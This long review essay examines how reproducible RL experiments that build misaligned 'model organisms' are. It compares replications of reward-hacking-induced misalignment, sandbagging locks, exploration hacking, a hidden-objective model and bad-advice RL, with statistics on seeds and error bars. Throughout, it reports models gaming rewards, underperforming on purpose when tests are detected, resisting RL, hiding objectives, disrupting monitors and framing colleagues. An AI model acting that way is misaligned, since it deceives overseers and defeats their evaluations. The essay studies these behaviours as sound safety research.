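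All three teams got models to hack. In the UK AISI experiment, every model learned to hack at most values of β when the prompt described the hacks. After SDF alone, both Olmo models learned to hack with both seeds, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Yudelson and Ivanov's GPT-OSS-120B learned to hack without a description, and often wrote "let's cheat" before trying. Their models also hacked more often than the untrained versions on tasks they hadn't seen in training, although they tended to try one exploit and then give up.

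The spread to other behaviour was much less reliable. Yudelson and Ivanov ran all six of Anthropic's misalignment tests on both models before and after training. Scores were close to zero except on Monitor Disruption, which Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training. An automated search also found no significant differences between the trained and untrained GPT-OSS.

They even tried to provoke misalignment by adding a warning, partway through training, that hacking was evil and that the model must never do it. The theory was that a model that kept hacking anyway might come to see itself as bad. The reward dipped briefly, then recovered as the model went back to hacking. After about 50 steps, its behaviour on the misalignment tests had not changed. This was a fairly weak test of the theory, because the model had already learned to hack before it saw the warning and never mentioned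 the warning in its written reasoning.

The results from Golechha and colleagues are in between. The table shows the runs from their main lists of scores. It leaves out three Olmo-32B runs in an appendix, from a comparison of different prompts and KL penalties. The last column is the team's overall misalignment score, and all other figures are percentages of tests with a misaligned response.

| Source of the hacks | Model and run | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption | Overall score |
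|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDF | Olmo-7B, seed 1 | 65 | 4 | 12.8 |
| SDF | Olmo-7B, seed 2 | 39 | 10 | 10.0 |
| SDF | Olmo-32B, seed 1 | 25 | 9 | 6.3 |
| SDF | Olmo-32B, seed 2 | 15 | 15 | 5.7 |
| SDF and prompt | Olmo-7B, seed 1 | 44 | 2 | 10.1 |
| SDF and prompt | Olmo-7B, seed 2 | 71 | 3 | 14.8 |
| SDF and prompt | Olmo-32B, seed 1 | 16 | 3 | 5.6 |
| SDF and prompt | GPT-OSS-20B, seed 2 | 0 | 14 | 2.3 |
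| Prompt | Olmo-7B, β = 0 | 18 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Prompt | Olmo-7B, β = 0.02 | 18 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Prompt | Olmo-32B, β = 0 | 27 | 7 | 6.4 |
| Prompt | GPT-OSS-20B, β = 0 | 4 | 18 | 4.1 |

Some of these rates are very high, but only on certain tests. Olmo-7B often framed a colleague and rarely interfered with the monitor, while GPT-OSS-20B did the opposite. On the other two tests in the score, in which the model answers questions about its values and its attitude to oversight, the rates were mostly below 6 percent and never above 12 percent. For Olmo-7B with seed 1, Frame Colleague alone accounts for 84 percent of the overall score.

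The overall score also seems too low. The team started with Anthropic's six tests and dropped two that did not suit open models, but the published figures equal the sum of the remaining four rates divided by six. Averaging over four tests would give Olmo-7B 19.3 percent with seed 1, instead of the 12.8 in the table. Dividing by six lowers every model's score by the same third, so comparisons within the study still hold.

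### Two seeds of the same recipe

Two SDF runs of Olmo-7B used the same recipe, but one model framed a colleague in 65 percent of tests and the other in 39 percent. The published rates are all whole percentages, including odd numbers, which suggests 100 tests per model. If so, the 26-point gap is 3.8 standard errors, too large to be explained by chance in the tests, so the two models do behave differently.

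The gap between seeds is almost the same size in the accidental setting, but there seed 2 was worse, at 71 percent against 44 for seed 1. Averaged over both seeds, the rate was 52 percent with SDF alone and 57.5 percent with the prompt added. That difference is much smaller than the gap between seeds, so we can't tell from these runs whether the prompt had any effect. Golechha and colleagues say their most egregiously misaligned models came from this setting. That is true of individual transcripts, but they also note that the setting's overall scores were not notably higher.

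These gaps probably understate the variation. Golechha and colleagues ran RL with two seeds on each SDF model, so both runs apparently share one SDF stage. Repeating SDF separately for each run might have changed the results further.

Variation this large makes the choice of error bar important. Pooled error bars treat every test as a separate observation, regardless of which run it came from. Across the two Olmo-7B runs, the model framed a colleague in 104 of 200 tests, or 52 percent, with a pooled 95 percent interval of about 45 to 59 percent. The rates in the individual runs were 65 and 39 percent, both outside that interval. A run-level interval treats each training run as one observation, which leaves only two here. Their average has a standard error of 13 points, and with two observations a 95 percent interval extends 12.7 standard errors each way, so it covers every possible rate from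 0 to 100 percent.

The two sources of uncertainty add up like this:

variance of the average = s²/R + p(1 − p)/(R × m)

Here s is the standard deviation between runs, R is the number of runs, m is the number of tests per run and p is the average rate. Extra tests per run shrink only the second term. With 1,000 tests per run instead of 100, the pooled interval would shrink to about a third of its width, but the run-level standard error would still be about 13 points.

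### What Jose and Stastny's runs show

Jose and Stastny pool the test results across runs to calculate the error bars in their main chart. In an appendix, they warn that pooling can understate the variation between runs, and they repeat the comparison with each run reduced to a single score. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and averages ten measures. Eight come from Petri, a tool in which one AI model stages long conversations with the model under test and another grades them. The other two are the rates for Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague.

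On this measure, the SDF models that learned to hack scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the ordinary Llama models that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Jose and Stastny tested the difference with a permutation test, which measures how often randomly relabelling the runs would produce a gap at least as large. There are 126 ways to pick four runs out of nine, and only the real labelling gives a gap this big, so p = 1/126, or about 0.008. That is the smallest p-value possible when comparing four runs with five, so a wider gap would not have lowered it.

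This is sound evidence from nine runs, and a far better test than the 2017 t-test on whole learning curves. But the p-value does not concern Anthropic's main claim, that hacking made models more misaligned. Both groups consist of models that hacked, so the comparison shows only that SDF made such models more misaligned.

Part of the gap also existed before RL began. The invented articles alone had raised the Monitor Disruption rate from about 0 to about 0.9. Combined with the other published figures, that puts the SDF model at about 0.36 before it learned to hack, and ordinary Llama at about 0.24. The lowest-scoring SDF hacker scored 0.37, almost the same as the SDF model before RL.

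Jose and Stastny deal with this by dropping Monitor Disruption, which critics have called unrealistic. On the remaining nine measures, learning to hack raised the SDF model's score from 0.298 to 0.432, while the same RL with the hacks patched raised it only to 0.334. The difference between SDF and ordinary models that learned to hack remains significant (p = 0.016). So learning to hack seems to have caused additional misalignment in the SDF models.

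The evidence is weaker for ordinary Llama, which is the closer match to Anthropic's prompted experiment. Without Monitor Disruption, hacking raised its score from 0.265 to 0.298. The five runs' scores on all ten measures span 0.11, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.05 and a standard error of about 0.02 for their average. If the runs vary about as much on nine measures as on ten, the rise of 0.033 is only about one and a half standard errors. They may well vary less, since Monitor Disruption is an erratic test. On all ten measures, every hacking run also scored above ordinary Llama, and the learning curves show misalignment rising when hacking takes off. Still, the paper reports no run-level test of hackers against non-hackers, which is the comparison a replication most needs.

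### Which checkpoints and runs were counted

Jose and Stastny scored the last checkpoint of each run, so they had no choice about which checkpoint to report. That choice probably matters little in their setup, because once every answer in a GRPO group hacks successfully, all the advantages are zero and the model stops changing. In the SDF runs, misalignment did stay flat from then on.

For every run but one, Golechha and colleagues hand-picked a checkpoint just after hacking peaked. They chose it by hacking rate, not misalignment score, which is a much milder form of selection than reporting the worst checkpoint of each run. But they had to judge where the peak was, and their runs were not always stable. In one run, Olmo-32B learned to hack and then stopped. In several long runs, the reward collapsed almost to zero before the model learned to hack a second time. A control run with the hacks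 disabled has no hacking peak, so the team couldn't use the same rule to pick its checkpoint. For the exception, an SDF run of Olmo-7B, they published the misalignment results at every checkpoint, so readers can see how much the choice matters there.

The team's main list of scores for the prompted setting covers four runs, labelled as having the most egregious misalignment. The appendix likewise lists the three highest-scoring runs from another comparison. The team doesn't hide the other runs, which appear in charts, but a reader who averages only the listed scores will overestimate the effect.

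Golechha and colleagues list the prompted Olmo-7B run with β = 0 among their four most misaligned runs, but their accounts conflict on whether it learned to hack. When another researcher asked in the comments under the post whether the run had failed to learn hacking, the team confirmed that it had. Yet one of their chart captions describes its hacking rate as similar to that of the β = 0.02 run, and the researcher who asked had seen the same model hack 100 percent of the time after 300 steps. If the team's reply is correct, a model that never learned to hack framed a colleague in 18 percent of tests, as often as one that did. That would count against the link between hacking and misalignment in this setting.

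It is similarly unclear how Jose and Stastny counted runs that never learned to hack. Their learning curves average misalignment separately for runs that hacked and runs that didn't, and misalignment rose only in the runs that hacked. They don't say how many runs didn't hack, or whether such a run counts as one of the five in its condition. They report only that the SDF model learned to hack more reliably than ordinary Llama.

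Splitting the runs this way is reasonable for studying what hacking does to a model, but the researchers did not assign hacking at random. Honest solutions fail in their tasks, so a model that never hacks earns almost no reward and barely changes. It may stay well behaved for that reason, whatever effect hacking has. RL on the patched tasks is a better control, as long as those tasks gave the model something to learn. A developer who wants to know the risk of training on hackable tasks needs the average over all runs, including those in which the model never found a hack.

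Yudelson and Ivanov also discarded a stretch near the end of a run, where GPT-OSS-120B had started to output random words in a small share of its answers. They disclosed this and warned that the underlying problem might have affected earlier checkpoints in subtler ways. The cut is unlikely to have changed the result, because misalignment was near zero at all the checkpoints they tested.

### Two disagreements about method

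MacDiarmid and colleagues found that SDF, the training on invented articles, did not by itself make their model more misaligned, so any later increase in misalignment had to come from RL. But Golechha and colleagues found that SDF alone made two of their four models, Olmo-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, significantly more misaligned.

Anthropic's team and Golechha and colleagues used different articles. According to Jose and Stastny, the Anthropic team tried several sets of articles, mixed with different amounts of ordinary text. It settled on a mixture with only 1 percent invented articles because the model started out well behaved and became strongly misaligned after RL. Golechha and colleagues imitated Anthropic's default set and added no ordinary text. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's, which holds for one mixture. But dilution may not be the decisive difference, because when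 Jose and Stastny diluted their own articles to 10 and then 1 percent, initial misalignment rose slightly.

Anthropic picked the mixture with the strongest result. That is a sensible way to build a model organism, but some of that strength was probably luck, just as the best of several hyperparameter settings usually does worse on new seeds. Other teams should have expected a weaker effect even if they had copied everything else.

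The second disagreement is over inoculation. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo-7B once with each of six additions to the prompt. They found the most misalignment on Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption with the inoculation prompts, which were supposed to prevent it. Jose and Stastny summarize this as no measurable benefit on the models tested, but this was only one model, run once per prompt. If these runs vary as much as those after SDF, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 26 points, so even a very effective prompt could look harmful. Golechha's team also used β = 0.02, which they later thought reduces misalignment and so leaves less for a prompt to prevent. When a commenter asked what to conclude, they agreed that the experiment was weak evidence.

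Jose and Stastny's evidence is better. Their inoculated Llama models still learned to hack, but scored about the same as models that never learned to hack. As with the main effect, the paper shows this in a chart with run-level intervals and gives no p-value. One of their two inoculation prompts worked unreliably on the SDF model, even though the articles had taught that model to approve of hacking. On balance, the rebuilds support inoculation prompting in one model and leave it untested in the others.

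### Why did the results differ?

The choice of model explains more of the pattern than anything else. GPT-OSS-120B is the only model that two teams trained, and both got it to hack without making it broadly misaligned. In the UK AISI experiment, the prompt alone hardly raised the model's misalignment, and combining the prompt with SDF lowered it significantly. Olmo models had the same tasks and tests in that experiment, but they framed colleagues at high rates.

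Yudelson and Ivanov did make both GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi broadly misaligned by finetuning them on insecure code, the method other researchers first used to demonstrate emergent misalignment in early 2025. This also shows that their tests can detect broad misalignment. So the resistance seems to be specific to RL, or to how these models respond to it.

Model size does not explain the different results. Golechha and colleagues suggested that consistent misalignment might need models with more than 500 billion weights, but Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion, and their own 7-billion-weight Olmo had higher scores after SDF than the 32-billion one. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post proposed that models already trained to reason at length are less susceptible. The published results fit this fairly well, since Kimi and GPT-OSS are reasoning models and the versions of Llama and Olmo in these experiments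 are not. But the two groups also differ in developers, earlier safety training and much else. GPT-OSS-20B also still interfered with the monitor in 14 to 18 percent of tests, despite being a reasoning model.

How the model learns about the hacks may also explain why the results differed. Yudelson and Ivanov were the only team to give the model no information in advance, and the only one to see no effect. They suggest that SDF may teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character, so that a model that learns to hack also picks up the character's other traits. Jose and Stastny's results fit this explanation, since articles praising hacking made the later misalignment worse. SDF can't be necessary, because Anthropic, UK AISI, and Jose and Stastny all saw some misalignment with the prompt alone, but a prompt that describes the hacks might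 have a similar effect.

The cleanest comparison of SDF and prompting on open models would be within the UK AISI experiment, but its results differed between the two Olmo models. The overall score was more than twice as high after SDF as with the prompt for Olmo-7B, and about the same for Olmo-32B. The team also started the SDF runs from an earlier stage of Olmo's training and changed two settings to encourage exploration, so even the difference for Olmo-7B might not be due to the articles.

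The two teams proposed opposite theories about the variety of hacks. Golechha and colleagues thought that a model with only three hacks to learn would memorize them, and that more varied hacks would produce more misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied tasks and found no misalignment. They suggest that varied tasks may teach a model a collection of separate tricks, while a few repeated hacks teach it that it is a cheat. They call this explanation somewhat post hoc and note that Anthropic's tasks were probably more varied than theirs. Neither theory fits all the results, since Jose and Stastny found misalignment with two hacks and Anthropic found it with production tasks.

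The KL penalty can explain some differences within the UK AISI experiment, but not Yudelson and Ivanov's result. In a June 2026 follow-up, UK AISI repeated the comparison with three seeds of Olmo-32B and confirmed that the penalty leads models to hack without mentioning the hacking in their written reasoning. Models that did mention it showed about three times as much misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov used no penalty, so on this account they should have seen more misalignment, but they saw less.

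Changes to the tests probably explain part of the gap between Anthropic's results and UK AISI's. Golechha and colleagues replaced the original, error-prone graders with a single strict one that looks for clearly evil intent, power-seeking, deception or deliberate harm. Stricter grading lowers the scores, and it also makes them more accurate for open models, which produce more gibberish than Claude. Grading can't explain why Yudelson and Ivanov found nothing. They used a different grader, and they note that changing the grader would make little difference when rates are around 1 percent.

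The scores aren't comparable between studies. Ordinary Llama scores about 0.24 on Jose and Stastny's scale before any training, because the Petri measures include milder faults such as a disappointing response. It is not necessarily more misaligned than an Olmo-7B that scores 12.8 percent and frames a colleague in most tests.

For comparison, Golechha and colleagues also finetuned Olmo-32B on insecure code, which raised its overall misalignment score by about 4 points. Its scores after RL, between 4.4 and 8.6 percent in the runs they list, are therefore not obviously low for this model. As another commenter suggested, Anthropic's result may be stronger partly because Claude is easier to push into a consistent bad character, but only Anthropic can test that.

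### Chance and unpublished failures

Chance better explains why the effect varied in size between runs than why it appeared at all. In all four Olmo-7B runs with SDF, the model framed colleagues in at least 39 percent of tests, so another seed would probably have given a different rate, but not zero. The cause is still in doubt for Olmo-7B after SDF, because the control model with hacks disabled also drifted slightly towards misalignment. Golechha and colleagues say this drift makes the rise in the overall score with seed 1 less clearly significant.

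Yudelson and Ivanov list too few seeds, too little training and poorly chosen hyperparameters among the possible reasons for their result. They refer to "the gpt-oss-120b run" in the singular, which suggests they trained that model only once, and they had more trouble training Kimi. If their recipe produced misalignment in half of all runs, there would be about a one-in-four chance of seeing none after running each model once. The UK AISI results for GPT-OSS-120B make bad luck a less likely explanation for that model, but there is no second study of Kimi.

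The published studies may also overrepresent successful attempts. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post wrote that, as far as they knew, several private or unpublished attempts to produce emergent misalignment by teaching models to hack had failed, some of them before Anthropic's paper, and had gone unpublished for that reason. The commenter gave no names, numbers or details. A second commenter mentioned unpublished results, their own and others', that seemed to fit the idea about reasoning models, but was not very confident in them. This is hearsay, but it fits a familiar pattern in which researchers who find no effect have little to write about unless a well-known paper had reported one.

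Failed attempts of this kind would not undermine the claim that hacking can lead to broad misalignment, but they would matter for how often it does. Some may not test the link at all, because a model has to learn to hack before anyone can see what hacking does to it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that a Qwen 3 model learned to hack only slowly in its RL tasks. Both GPT-OSS models failed to learn to hack when Golechha and colleagues relied on SDF alone.

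## How many runs stand behind other RL-based model organisms?

Researchers have trained many worrying traits besides reward hacking into models, but other teams have repeated few of those experiments as closely as they have repeated Anthropic's work on reward hacking. To judge how repeatable such a result is, readers usually have to rely on what the original team reported about its runs.

This reporting varies widely across six works. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) used RL to make models fail tests on cue. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained a model to resist RL itself. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI rewarded a reasoning model for bad advice. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*,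 Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt an Anthropic model with a hidden objective, but replaced RL with a simpler method. EleutherAI tried to produce reward hacking with its testbed, djinn. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used only supervised finetuning, so their work is a useful comparison but not an example of RL.

This is a hand-picked sample, so it can't give a rate for the field. In the table, "not stated" means the experiment's description doesn't include the information.

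| | Tan and colleagues | Jang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Sheshadri and colleagues | EleutherAI | Dubiński and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | Qwen3-14B | o3-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3 (8B and 14B) | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 |
| Method | GRPO | GRPO or supervised finetuning to add the trait, GRPO to remove it | RL, algorithm not stated | Preference training (not RL) | RL, algorithm not stated | Supervised finetuning only (not RL) |
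| Runs per condition | 5 | Not stated | Not stated for RL | One released model | Not stated; one shown | 3, sometimes 6 |
| Seeds varied | Yes | Not stated | Not stated for RL | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Choice of checkpoint | After 200 steps, if the model passed a minimum test | By number of training steps | Latest one below a limit on incoherence | Not stated | Not stated | After one pass through the data |
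| Failed runs | Every run listed; rejected models not counted | "Extensive iteration", no count | One run that never reached full reward | A weaker version without preference training | Many variants, no count | Not stated |
| Error bars | None; results for each run | Not stated | Not stated for RL | Not stated | None | 95 percent bootstrap, unit not stated |
| Released | Code and models | Code and weights | Code for data and tests | Model and data | Not stated | Code |

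### Fifteen RL runs, all listed

Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. Tan and colleagues studied whether an auditor can recover the hidden ability. They trained models with GRPO on multiple-choice science questions, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer on ordinary questions and 1 for a wrong answer when the prompt said an evaluation was in progress. They ran five seeds on each of three base models, and did the same for two methods of hiding the ability without RL.

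To undo a lock, they compared the model's internal activity on 40 questions with and without the notice, and found the direction in which the two differed most consistently. They then reset the activity along that direction to its honest value at a single layer of the network. They measured success as the share of the lost accuracy that came back:

recovery = (accuracy after the reset − locked accuracy) / (honest accuracy − locked accuracy)

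The Qwen model from the second seed got 95 percent of questions right when honest and 20 percent when locked. The reset raised its accuracy to about 53 percent, a recovery of 0.44. Recovery was at least 0.84 on the other four Qwen seeds. If a recovery of 0.7 or more counts as a success, the method worked on 13 of the 15 RL-trained models. An appendix gives figures for all 15, including the two failures.

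Fewer seeds could easily have given a cleaner and less accurate result. If the team had trained one RL model per base model, there would have been a 64 percent chance that all three succeeded. If it had run only the second Qwen seed, it might have concluded that the method doesn't work on Qwen. Five seeds are still too few to rank the base models, since four successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate from 28 to 99 percent.

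The individual runs also show a split among the RL models that the averages hide. A perfect sandbagger would get no questions right when locked. All 15 models that learned the lock by supervised finetuning came close, with at most 4 percent right, but only two of the 15 RL models did. The other 13 got between 20 and 27 percent right, and ten of those answered every question with the same letter.

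Always answering C is wrong about three-quarters of the time, so it earns most of the reward. GRPO also has trouble improving on it, because a group of identical answers provides no learning signal. The team sampled answers with extra randomness, which should help prevent this, but most runs apparently got stuck there anyway, much as a Hopper can get stuck standing still. The finetuned models learned from fixed examples and came out alike, which is consistent with self-generated data making runs diverge. But those examples also gave a particular wrong letter for each question. That is a much clearer signal than a reward for any wrong letter, and could also explain the similarity.

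This doesn't undermine the claim about recovery, because the reset worked on nine of the ten single-letter models and four of the other five. But it matters for anyone who wants to use one of these models to study sandbagging. A model that answers C whenever it sees the notice doesn't have to work out the right answer in order to avoid it, so it may be a poor stand-in for a model that underperforms strategically.

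Tan and colleagues may still have selected runs through their minimum test, which required a model to be at least 20 percentage points less accurate when locked. They don't say how many models failed it. However, the seeds in the appendix run from 0 to 4 without gaps for every base model and lock, which suggests that they didn't replace failed seeds with new ones once the settings were final. They did adjust the settings beforehand, halving the learning rate because the Mistral models gave the same letter for every answer at the standard rate.

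The repeated runs also support a negative result. The single-layer reset failed on all 15 models with the third kind of lock, which rewrites the model's internal activity at many layers. If the reset worked on one such model in five, 15 failures in a row would happen less than 4 percent of the time, so this result is much stronger evidence than a single failure would have been.

### Can a model resist RL?

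Jang and colleagues studied exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids actions that training would reward, so that RL can't reinforce them. If a dangerous model could do this, a developer using RL to measure its capabilities would underestimate them.

Earlier work had mixed results. According to Jang and colleagues, one team in 2024 tried to use RL to remove hidden behaviours set off by a trigger and largely failed, while another largely succeeded in using RL to restore abilities locked behind a password. In their own experiments, Jang and colleagues first train a model to underperform, which they call locking, and then try to restore the ability with ordinary RL.

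In the simplest case, the researchers locked Qwen3-14B by training it with GRPO on tasks that required fast GPU code, with a reward of −1 for a correct program and +0.5 for one that compiled but was wrong. When they later rewarded correct programs, the locked model's performance stayed low for more than 500 steps. An ordinary Qwen3-14B that had only been told to underperform returned to normal within 100 steps. The result seems to come from one locked model and one attempt to unlock it.

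That is enough for the main claim, which is only that "such resistance strategies can exist". The team also checked the alternative explanation, that its RL didn't work, by showing that the same procedure restored other models' performance.

The best evidence comes from models that underperform only in some contexts. The team used supervised finetuning to make Qwen3-14B write faulty code whenever a task imported Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software package for safety tests. The model passed about 65 percent of test cases without the import and 20 percent with it. RL hardly changed the strongly locked version's performance with the import. Both conditions come from the same model and run, so luck in the seed can't explain the gap between them. The team repeated the RL with three other combinations of settings, and the strongly locked model resisted each time. These repeats are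 better evidence than one run, and arguably a harder test than three new seeds. But the weakly and strongly locked versions are checkpoints from 40 and 180 steps of what appears to be a single finetuning run, so the repeats don't show how reliably finetuning locks a model.

The paper's comparative claims are weaker. On multiple-choice biology questions, the team compared a model that tried to answer wrongly with one that always tried to pick the shortest answer. Under RL, the first model's score rose from 25 percent to over 50, while the second's stayed flat, even though the second followed its rule only 80 percent of the time and the first 95 percent. Jang and colleagues conclude that the strategy matters more than how reliably the model follows it. Their explanation also fits the single-letter sandbaggers, since a model that always picks the shortest answer likewise fills each GRPO group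 with identical answers.

The mechanism is plausible, but it implies that the resistance should be fragile. If a model follows its rule on 80 percent of attempts, all the answers in a group of four will follow it 41 percent of the time, and in a group of eight only 17 percent. According to the main text, the shortest-answer model resisted entirely, even with larger groups. But according to an appendix, with groups of eight it resisted "in most runs", and in one case the resistance broke after roughly 500 steps. The team doesn't say how many runs there were, and one break in three would be much stronger evidence of fragility than one in twenty. The late break also casts some doubt on the results for the other models, since a flat curve over 500 steps doesn't rule out a break at step 600.

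Jang and colleagues also conclude that finetuning is necessary for robust resistance. Yet on the GPU tasks, a model prompted with only three examples of subtle underperformance also stayed well below normal performance for over 500 steps, although the team judged it less robust than the RL-locked model. More examples made the prompted models more resistant on these tasks but less resistant on the Inspect tasks. The team suggests this is because subtly flawed code is harder to produce from examples alone. Neither comparison was repeated, so chance would explain the reversal just as well.

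Their most striking result comes from biology questions with a search tool. On questions tagged as evaluations, the locked model became less accurate during RL, even though accuracy earned reward. This may be resistance, but the reward also included a bonus for using the tool, and the model learned to search more. On tagged questions it searched for useless phrases such as "biology studies", which let it collect the bonus and still answer worse. A second run might well show flat accuracy instead of a decline. That would undermine the claim that RL made the model worse, but not the existence claim.

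Jang and colleagues say that building these models took "careful design and extensive iteration". They name some choices that failed, such as training too few added weights, but don't say how many attempts they made. The published models therefore show that resistance is possible, but they don't show how easily it arises. Jang and colleagues don't claim that it arises on its own, and they found no spontaneous exploration hacking when they tested current models without special training.

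### Bad advice and cheating at OpenAI

The first demonstrations of emergent misalignment used supervised finetuning. Wang and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score, could have the same effect. They trained o3-mini and a version of it without safety training, using a grader that rewarded incorrect answers in one of four areas: code, health, law or car maintenance. They also trained comparison models with a grader that rewarded correct answers. The models rewarded for incorrect answers became broadly misaligned in many of these areas.

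The paper plots three seeds for each of its finetuned GPT-4o models but does not report how many RL runs there were. Even if there was only one per condition, the claim that the effect exists is well supported, because the effect appeared in several separately trained models and not in their counterparts. The areas are rough replications of one another.

The team also had a written rule for choosing checkpoints. Misalignment and incoherence both grew during training, so the team used the latest checkpoint with less than 5 percent incoherent answers (and less than 15 percent by a looser definition). Anyone can apply that rule to a new run, which wouldn't be possible if the team had picked checkpoints by eye. But the rule affects comparisons between runs, because a run that stays coherent for longer gets more training before the team measures it, and so has more time to become misaligned.

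Wang and colleagues also report that, under RL, models without safety training became much more misaligned than models with it. They found no such pattern under supervised finetuning. They suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more in RL because the model learns from its own answers. That may be right, but the finetuning experiments used GPT-4o and the RL experiments used o3-mini, so the base model changed along with the method. The RL comparison also has only four pairs of runs, one for each area, unless the team ran more than it reports. If safety training made no difference, the same kind of model would still be more misaligned in all four pairs one time in eight.

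An appendix, published several months before Anthropic's paper, covers reward hacking. One o3-mini model learned to cheat on about 80 percent of programming tasks, while another, trained on the same kind of tasks with a stricter grader, almost never tried to cheat. Both scored zero on the main misalignment test. In three further tests for subtler effects, the cheating model more often claimed to have used tools it didn't have and removed safety checks, but was no more likely to invent facts about events after its training.

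The paper compares one cheating model with one other model. It also plots scores on two of the tests during training, and the cheating model's scores rise. Successive checkpoints of one run aren't independent, so the rise doesn't count as repeated confirmation. The 2017 test on HalfCheetah has the same weakness. The team also chose new tests after the first showed no increase, which made a chance finding more likely, though they did report the first test. A GPT-4o model finetuned on examples of cheating got worse on all three tests, which gives the result some support. The safest reading is that cheating in RL did not make this o3-mini broadly misaligned but may have made it more deceptive.

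### The model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic researchers built a model with a secret goal and had four teams investigate it. The researchers first trained the model on invented articles about 52 supposed biases in the reward models used for RLHF, such as scoring answers higher when they recommend films. They then used supervised finetuning and RL to teach it to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

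Sheshadri and colleagues, who also published through Anthropic, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B with the same articles. Because RL needs complex software, they instead used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on prepared pairs of better and worse answers. The rebuilt model exploited biases that the team had held out of the DPO stage, and after further training it almost never confessed. The rebuild succeeded in these respects, but it can't show whether the original RL recipe gives the same model twice.

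One result differed between the original and rebuilt models. Asking the original model to continue a text about an assistant with strange habits exposed its secret in 11.4 percent of samples, and having it write the user's side of a conversation did so in 1.2 percent. In the rebuilt model both methods essentially failed, with 100 samples each. The user-side results are consistent, because a true rate of 1.2 percent would produce no confessions in 100 samples about 30 percent of the time. But sampling chance would almost never produce a gap as large as the one for text continuation, so the two models do differ. The cause could be the base model, DPO, the training against confessions or simply a different run, and more samples from the same two models wouldn't show which.

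Sheshadri and colleagues also conclude that DPO instils hidden objectives better than supervised finetuning alone, because a finetuned version generalized less well to the held-out biases. They describe only one model of each kind, so this comparison is tentative. Their main purpose was to release a model for testing auditing methods, and one model is enough for that because everyone who downloads it studies the same weights. But a method that does well on one released model might fail on another from the same recipe. The reset that Tan and colleagues tested worked on four Qwen seeds and failed on the fifth.

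### Counting failures and checking surprises

EleutherAI published a mostly unsuccessful attempt to train models to reward hack. Its testbed has about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, with hints in the problem descriptions. Its Qwen models learned to hack slowly, whether they had one attempt at each problem or several, and with every mix of exploits and hyperparameters the team tried. Only prompts that explicitly asked for hacks made a difference. The one training curve the team shows overstates the hacking because it also counts honest attempts that were wrong but passed weak tests.

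These failed runs are useful evidence against the idea that any model will learn to hack if the tasks allow it. They would be more useful if the team had said how many there were, since five and fifty would support very different estimates of how often the recipe works. The team then turned to supervised finetuning and found that GPT-OSS-20B carried hacking over to new exploits about 25 percent of the time without being asked, compared with under 5 percent for Qwen 3 32B. It continued with GPT-OSS. Choosing the base model that shows the trait most readily makes sense for building a model organism, but a high hacking rate in the resulting model would partly reflect that choice.

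Dubiński and colleagues' runs were cheap enough to repeat. They finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, with three seeds for each mixture. With 20 percent insecure code, GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembles the training data, 22 percent of its answers were misaligned.

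On some individual questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell as the share rose. Because this was unexpected, the team trained six models instead of three at shares of 20, 50 and 90 percent. The intervals for the peak and the low point did not overlap, and the team concluded that the dip wasn't noise. Doubling the seeds was a good way to test a surprising result, but the conclusion depends on how the team bootstrapped the intervals, and the paper doesn't specify whether they resampled whole models or individual answers. If they resampled answers, the intervals pool answers across models and are probably too narrow.

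## Where does the parallel hold, where does it fail, and which reforms fit?

The case for doubting model organism research because of what happened in deep RL has three steps:

1. Many deep RL comparisons were unreliable because results varied between seeds, depended on barely documented details of the code, and reflected uneven tuning and the choice of which runs to report.
2. Experiments that build model organisms with RL have the same weaknesses.
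3. Their conclusions therefore deserve the same doubt.

The evidence from 2017 to 2019 supports the first step only in a limited form. Most of the published agents did run and hop. The doubt was about how large an improvement was, which algorithm was better, and why. So "the same doubt" about the alignment papers can't be doubt that their models were misaligned.

### Do model organisms have the same weaknesses?

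How much a model organism varies between seeds depends on the behaviour. Directly rewarded traits tend to appear in every run. All 15 RL models that Tan and colleagues listed had learned to fail tests on cue. Side effects vary far more. For example, two Olmo-7B runs produced models that framed a colleague in 65 and 39 percent of tests. Emergent misalignment is by definition a side effect, so the best-known results in this area concern the less repeatable behaviour.

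The parallel is plausible for details of the code, but almost untested. Golechha and colleagues trained their models with DAPO, a later variant of GRPO. They skipped updates for groups of answers that offered nothing to learn from, let the model that wrote the answers lag one update behind the model in training, and gave passing the tests four times the weight of formatting the reasoning correctly. Any of these choices might matter as much as annealing did in PPO. Researchers have varied the KL penalty, which seems to matter, but nobody has switched the other choices on and off to see whether misalignment changes.

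The team did publish its settings, while the PPO paper gave only some of its own. It withheld the training code, which depends on internal infrastructure, but supplied a step-by-step guide for TRL, a public training library. It expects TRL's standard trainers to give the same results. They may, but the same assumption failed for two of the five PPO versions that Hundal and colleagues tested.

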